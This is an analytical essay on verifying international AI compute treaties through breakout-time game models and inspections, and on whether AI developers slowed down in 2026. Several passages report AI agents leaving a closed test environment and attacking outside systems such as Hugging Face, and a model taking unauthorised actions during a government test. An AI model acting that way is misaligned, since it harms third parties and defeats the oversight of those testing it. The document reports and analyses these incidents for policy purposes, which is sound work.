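A cap would let companies keep selling existing AI, but a cheater could hide forbidden training among the computing used to run it. Suppose inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the computing in a data centre with 100,000 chips. The missing 1 per cent equals the output of 1,000 chips, enough to reach the draft treaty's training limit in a month. Shutting the data centre down would rule out cheating there, but the company would lose the income that made the cap acceptable.

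Even a perfect test for training would miss some forbidden work, such as using a model to design experiments or write research code. The power use of this work may look the same as that of ordinary customer requests. Inspectors would have to read the requests, which may contain private information.

A country that cheats on an agreement can also start from existing models. Each nuclear bomb needs new fissile material, but a country can copy a capable model onto any suitable chips. Scher observes that most AI research now requires both experts and compute. If models could already replace the experts when an agreement began, a country would need only a hidden data centre to continue the research, and fewer people could report it.

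### A clock on agreements

Inspectors need to detect cheating while there is still time to respond. Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement needs to gain a dangerous capability or lead. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that breakout time gets shorter during a pause even if neither country improves its AI.

Gan imagines two countries that pause when the leader's AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stood still, because 81 per cent of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

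During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating after two years therefore has four times the research capacity it had at the start. It is still just as far behind, but it would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12.

To find out when cheating becomes too tempting, Gan gives each country the same payoffs:

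| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival cheats | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the choice between pausing and racing is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With monitoring, a country that catches its rival cheating in time resumes development, and both get the racing payoff of 1. A cheater that isn't caught in time gets 3.2. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is *p* + 3.2(1 − *p*), which falls to 2.5, the payoff from pausing, when *p* is about 32 per cent.

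If monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month against a country that is cheating, the chance of a finding within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this chance to reach the 32 per cent needed for deterrence within a breakout time of *w* months, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so a shorter breakout time requires more monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Since pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that level, monitoring can deter cheating only if breakout takes at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months, the follower's breakout time falls below this, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than pausing adds.

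| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot begin |
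| The countries are equal, and a breakout needs 12 months of full-speed progress | 12.4 |

Sharing safety research makes the agreement last longer, because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. The agreement is shorter when the two sides are evenly matched, because a side that cheats has less catching up to do.

Even while the agreement works, it only makes cheating unattractive. A country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 per cent at the start would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

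The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The game also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, although in the underlying scenario a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still build the most advanced AI first. If the game used the scenario's risks, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart the race. The agreement would then work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan also leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in, which could end an agreement earlier.

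### What the clock means for Plan A

The pause in Plan A would last five years, from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as Gan's main example. Plan A could still work, because its inspectors and open research might make monitoring much cheaper. That depends on whether, at every stage, cheating would take long enough for the other country to detect it and respond, whether both countries would pay for the monitoring needed, and whether a country that was cheated would actually restart its own AI development.

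Plan A also lets other countries nearly catch up with the frontier, which speeds up the clock. For equal countries in Gan's 12-month case, breakout time in months is

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12)),

where *d* is the number of months since the pause began. This gives 12 months at the start, 3.9 after two years and about 16 days after five. Inspectors who needed several weeks to investigate a suspicious data centre would be too slow by the end.

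The two governments could slow the fall in breakout time by limiting new chips as well as how companies use them. In Gan's model, breakout time falls only because compute keeps growing, so a cap on new data centres would help the treaty last. Better algorithms could still shorten breakout time, which is another reason to restrict research.

### When only one country slows down

Gan also finds that some domestic rules could make the world less safe if a rival keeps racing. The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe under several policies for the leading country. The middle column gives the chance if all danger ends when the first country completes its most advanced AI, and the last column gives it if the danger continues until both countries have finished.

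| Leader's policy | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Delay before new models can help with research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling and the delay both reduce the leader's own risk, from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent respectively. But both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its AI is most capable, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up and add its own risk. Fixed shares of compute spread the slowdown over the whole period.

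Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period is a delay of this kind, so the result is a reason to seek the same rule in China, but a weak reason to reject the rule at home. The delay does harm only if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If the follower's work remains dangerous, the delay slightly lowers the total risk. The model also uses a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed as its starting point, which many people would dispute.

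### How an agreement should end

The parties also need to know when they can safely lift the limits. Finke's proposed organisation would have five years to set out conditions for doing so. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse.

Finke would not write the conditions into the treaty at the start, because the ones that are easy to check are poor measures of safety. It is easy to check whether five years have passed, and fairly easy to measure a fall in AI accidents and attacks. But someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose, and few incidents under a cap would not show that more powerful systems were safe.

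Direct tests of safety can mislead too. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A council of experts could weigh such evidence, but governments might reject its judgement, especially if they feared different dangers.

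Five years may be too long to wait for the first decision. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 19 months, well before Finke's organisation would have to finish its work. Governments could review the limits every few months, demand faster detection as breakout time shrinks, and schedule an earlier restart.

### What remains untested

Nobody has yet shown that these methods work together against a government determined to cheat. Kimpson's monitor still needs to be tested on thousands of chips, and the power-meter method needs to be tested in a real data centre. The strongest devices for intercepting data between chips would require manufacturers to redesign nearby hardware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspections could begin now, but they need many people and cannot monitor a site continuously.

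Whether governments would enforce the limits is just as uncertain. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse, yet no member has ever used this power. An AI treaty could include similar rights, and governments could still be afraid to use them.

Baker recommends starting with a limited system, because the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. For AI, a company could let foreign inspectors monitor one data centre while a separate team tried to hide a training run from them. Neither government would have to accept a limit first, and both would learn how much cheating they could expect to catch.

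## Do developers slow down while rivals and revenue push them on?

If the incentives to race are as strong as many of the models suggest, AI companies are likely to talk about slowing down more often than they actually slow down. Their conduct since 2023, when outsiders called for a pause, offers a test of this. In 2026, the leading developers began calling for a slowdown themselves.

### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's changing pledge

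On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company at the time.

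No leading company agreed to the pause. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its next large model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the letter asked, but for its own reasons and without promising its rivals anything. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was holding back or was between models.

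In September 2023, Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. The policy allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe through reckless AI development. In October 2024, Anthropic added a broader exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government for regulation.

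Similarly, in Tan's model of a race, a country gains no safety by waiting if it is certain its rival will deploy a dangerous system. But Anthropic's models would still add some risk, and if Anthropic lowered its safeguards, that could give other companies a reason to lower theirs.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This condition makes some sense because a leader has time to spare. But when several companies are within months of each other, each can honestly doubt that it is the leader, so a condition like this would not require any of them to pause.

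### The summer of 2026

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should set the rules.

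Anthropic did not say that it would itself slow down. Noah Giansiracusa, the mathematician who had seen no cause for alarm in its report, also doubted the company's sincerity. He told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a closed test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. A week later, employees of several AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build an international mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone.

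On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of the petition's signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the petition in early August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

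OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training that summer without waiting for an agreement, despite what the petition said about competitive pressure. OpenAI's pause began after it discovered the breach. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese news report based partly on OpenAI's own figures, the company stopped reinforcement learning for about two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Both companies thought flaws in this training had contributed to their agents' misbehaviour.

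On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on its unreleased Astra model because it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. It confined Astra to a more secure research environment. Over the following week, OpenAI cut the computing power for Astra-class models by 59.2 per cent but gave other models 17.2 per cent more, offsetting about 85 per cent of the reduction.

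These figures allow a rough estimate of how much OpenAI slowed down overall. If Astra-class models had been using 1 unit of computing power, they lost 0.59 units and other models gained about 0.50. That gain was a 17.2 per cent increase, so the other models had been using about 2.9 units, and all the models together about 3.9. The total fell by about 0.09 units, or only about 2 per cent. OpenAI slowed its most worrying model but kept nearly all its chips busy. On 1 September, less than four weeks after the delay began, it announced plans to release Astra broadly.

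Anthropic revealed its own pause in early September. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and had since resumed most of it. It had also stopped external cybersecurity tests of these models after disclosing three incidents in July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

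The companies' pauses probably overlapped, so neither lost much ground to the other. In a stag hunt, too, each player can safely show restraint if the other does, but accidents led to these pauses, which ended within weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions.

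### The September call and the antitrust problem

On 6 September, in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, asked the industry to slow down and called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI reported the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person. The agents were giving OpenAI the means to go faster at the time of Pachocki's appeal.

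Amodei's essay calling for pacing followed on 12 September, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned that week with a public warning about AI. Altman agreed the same day, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, points out that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. That alone does not explain his endorsement, because a slower Anthropic might rent less computing power. But Musk also runs a rival AI developer that could use the time to catch up.

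President Trump rejected the call within days because he wanted to keep the American lead over China. US antitrust law was also an obstacle to the companies slowing down together. It prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly could violate it even if its purpose was safety.

The Supreme Court considered a similar defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court ruled that an industry cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Technical safety standards are easier to defend, because courts can weigh their benefits against any loss of competition. AI companies would therefore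 probably face less legal risk if they agreed on how to test a model than if they agreed on how fast to improve it.

Amodei accepted that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, opposed an antitrust waiver. According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or new legislation before working on safety. A company can slow down alone without breaking antitrust law, and several can do so at once if each decides independently. But the petition's signatories wanted an assurance that their rivals would slow down too.

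### Evaluators, new models and delays

Anthropic's most immediate commitment in September was to let in outside evaluators. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Amodei wanted them to check that Anthropic followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

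Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that the White House had recommended similar steps for the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. The role he described would help outsiders check whether a company was keeping its promises, but it did not include the power to stop a training run.

Anthropic had also given METR about 11 weeks of internal data, covering mid-August to late October, and let it interview employees. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, say METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but AI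 companies give it free access to their models.

This shows that a company can sincerely want the industry to slow down while its own research speeds up. It does not show that Amodei's call was insincere, since he had given the acceleration as a reason for slowing down. Only about six weeks of the period METR studied came after his essay, too little time for new safety rules to have much effect.

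Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, which the company can meet through either an observed or an expected speed-up. In a document filed on 10 November for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than what current models had been observed to do. METR separately judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much progress was already accelerating.

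Neither company stopped releasing models. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of the 169 scored by OpenAI's previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the new record. Two days later Anthropic went public after raising $81 billion in the largest initial share offering ever (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI had said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

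On 30 November, 11 days after the share listing, Amodei announced a longer list of restraints. The table draws mainly on InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese technology report on the announcement and the reaction to it.

| Anthropic's step | What it holds back | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks | The next generation of models | Further training and use of existing models |
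| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in capability research | The fastest form of AI improving AI | Safety research, and capability research with older models |
| Hold some public releases until filters against misuse improve | Customers' access to those models | Work inside Anthropic |
| Delay full internal use of one frontier model | Most staff's use of that model | Testing and restricted use |
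| Move dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow | Some capability research | The work of the remaining teams |

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei, the CEO, argues that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic had no specific security incident to deal with and would wait longer if necessary.

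A six-week delay is substantial compared with a lead of a few months, but small compared with the acceleration METR found. Even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the previous year's pace. In practice, its researchers can improve existing models during the delay.

Outsiders also cannot easily check how much of the delay is deliberate. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would naturally spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving researchers away from capability work is a sacrifice, and a third thought an employee would expose a fake pause. These are reasons to doubt that the pause is completely fake, but they do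 not show how much it will delay the next model.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) focuses on the delay to public releases, which protects the public from misuse but does little to slow the race. Anthropic's limit on the internal use of one model is more relevant to the race, but the company has not adopted such a limit for every new model.

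OpenAI said on 18 November that it would suspend internal training if a model failed its safety standards, and described a system for halting the work of models in its research environment within 35 seconds. According to InfoQ, it had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet those standards. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities and raising the limit as safety methods improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold.

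### Disagreement over what to measure

A shared threshold requires a shared measure of progress. On 22 November Pachocki published OpenAI's record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The figures are logarithms of a related measure called perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models have scored below 0.8.

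Small changes in these figures can accompany large changes in ability. OpenAI's researchers began to see a run of solutions to open mathematical problems when working with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects a similar burst of discoveries about how to train AI, perhaps as early as 2027.

He suggested that companies individually adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until they had reached a specified safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning. Separate commitments might raise fewer antitrust problems than a joint agreement, though a court could still ask whether the companies had secretly agreed.

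Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but warns of its drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures only what a model learns in pretraining, so it misses what reinforcement learning adds.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows how much this can leave out. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o only 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss could not have stopped o3 without also stopping GPT-4o. It would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which both companies had blamed for their agents' behaviour in the summer. Companies could also use the wait to look for better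 training methods, then advance faster once the limit rose.

Lorica would also track AI's share of the work of building new models, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. AI's share comes closer to what Amodei's waiting period is meant to control, but it is harder to define because an agent can spend an hour on anything from fixing a small bug to choosing the next experiment.

The choice of measure could affect who has to slow down first. A limit on loss would hold back a company that is especially good at reinforcement learning less than one that is strongest in pretraining. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reported on 8 December that the two companies were sharing data on their progress but still disagreed about how to measure it and when to slow down. Publishing the curves was still a concession, because developers rarely reveal this kind of information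 to competitors.

### Competition, slow organisation or self-interest

Competition can explain most of this record. The companies stopped some work after their agents misbehaved, but soon resumed most of it, and they released stronger models within days of each other in November. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause as the race became closer. Amodei still considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Investors add to the pressure. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

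But companies still made some costly decisions despite competition. OpenAI put off its share offering, and Anthropic delayed pretraining although its rivals had not agreed to do the same. The companies may need time to organise. Within about four months of the petition, they had adopted waiting periods, published data they had previously kept secret and begun to admit evaluators. The 2023 letter had produced nothing comparable. Arms control took longer, with five years between McNamara's argument to Kosygin about missile defence and the treaty that limited it. AI developers may not have five years if their models keep speeding up their research.

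Critics see a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. After the November essay, Sacks said Anthropic's lobbyists were circulating a draft law in Congress. He wrote that the draft defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, although today's most advanced models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

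Sacks added that the draft counted all the training a model had ever received toward its threshold, so a small company that adapted a large open-weight model might have to pay for audits and give evaluators access. Amodei says he wants rules that apply only or mainly to frontier companies. If Sacks described the draft accurately, its threshold does not fit that aim. But a badly chosen threshold could be a mistake or an opening position, and it is weak evidence of why Anthropic delayed its own training.

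A commercial motive also fits some of this conduct better than the rest. A leading company gains from rules that restrain the companies behind it, but it has no obvious commercial reason to delay its own next model while rivals continue, unless the model was not ready anyway or the delay improves its reputation with customers and regulators. Amodei has said that reputation is part of his strategy. He thinks careful companies attract better staff, which pushes their competitors to become more careful too. On his account, restraint spreads partly because it benefits companies commercially, so finding such a benefit would not prove the restraint insincere.

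All three explanations predict that leading companies will call for pacing, ask for government help and keep releasing models. The evidence that could separate them concerns what the companies do when restraint costs them something:

| Evidence to look for | If competition is too strong | If organising takes time | If commercial motives dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's response if a rival takes a clear lead before January | It restarts pretraining before the safety work is finished | It finishes the work first, and rivals accept similar delays | It waits only if its next model was not ready |
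| Computing power used for capability research | It falls after an incident, then recovers | It falls, or grows more slowly, with each new commitment | It hardly changes, because companies move it between projects |
| Laws that bind only the largest developers | Companies support them if they also bind rivals | Companies support them and help to improve them | Leaders try to extend them to smaller competitors |
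| Waiting periods and safety thresholds after a year | Companies shorten or abandon them | More companies adopt them, and they become stricter | Leaders keep the ones that cost them least |

Embedded evaluators could collect much of this evidence, especially records of how a company uses its chips, but publishing it would be harder. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about Anthropic's progress, saying it could help other developers move faster. So an evaluator may be able to see whether a company has slowed down but not be allowed to show the evidence to the company's rivals.
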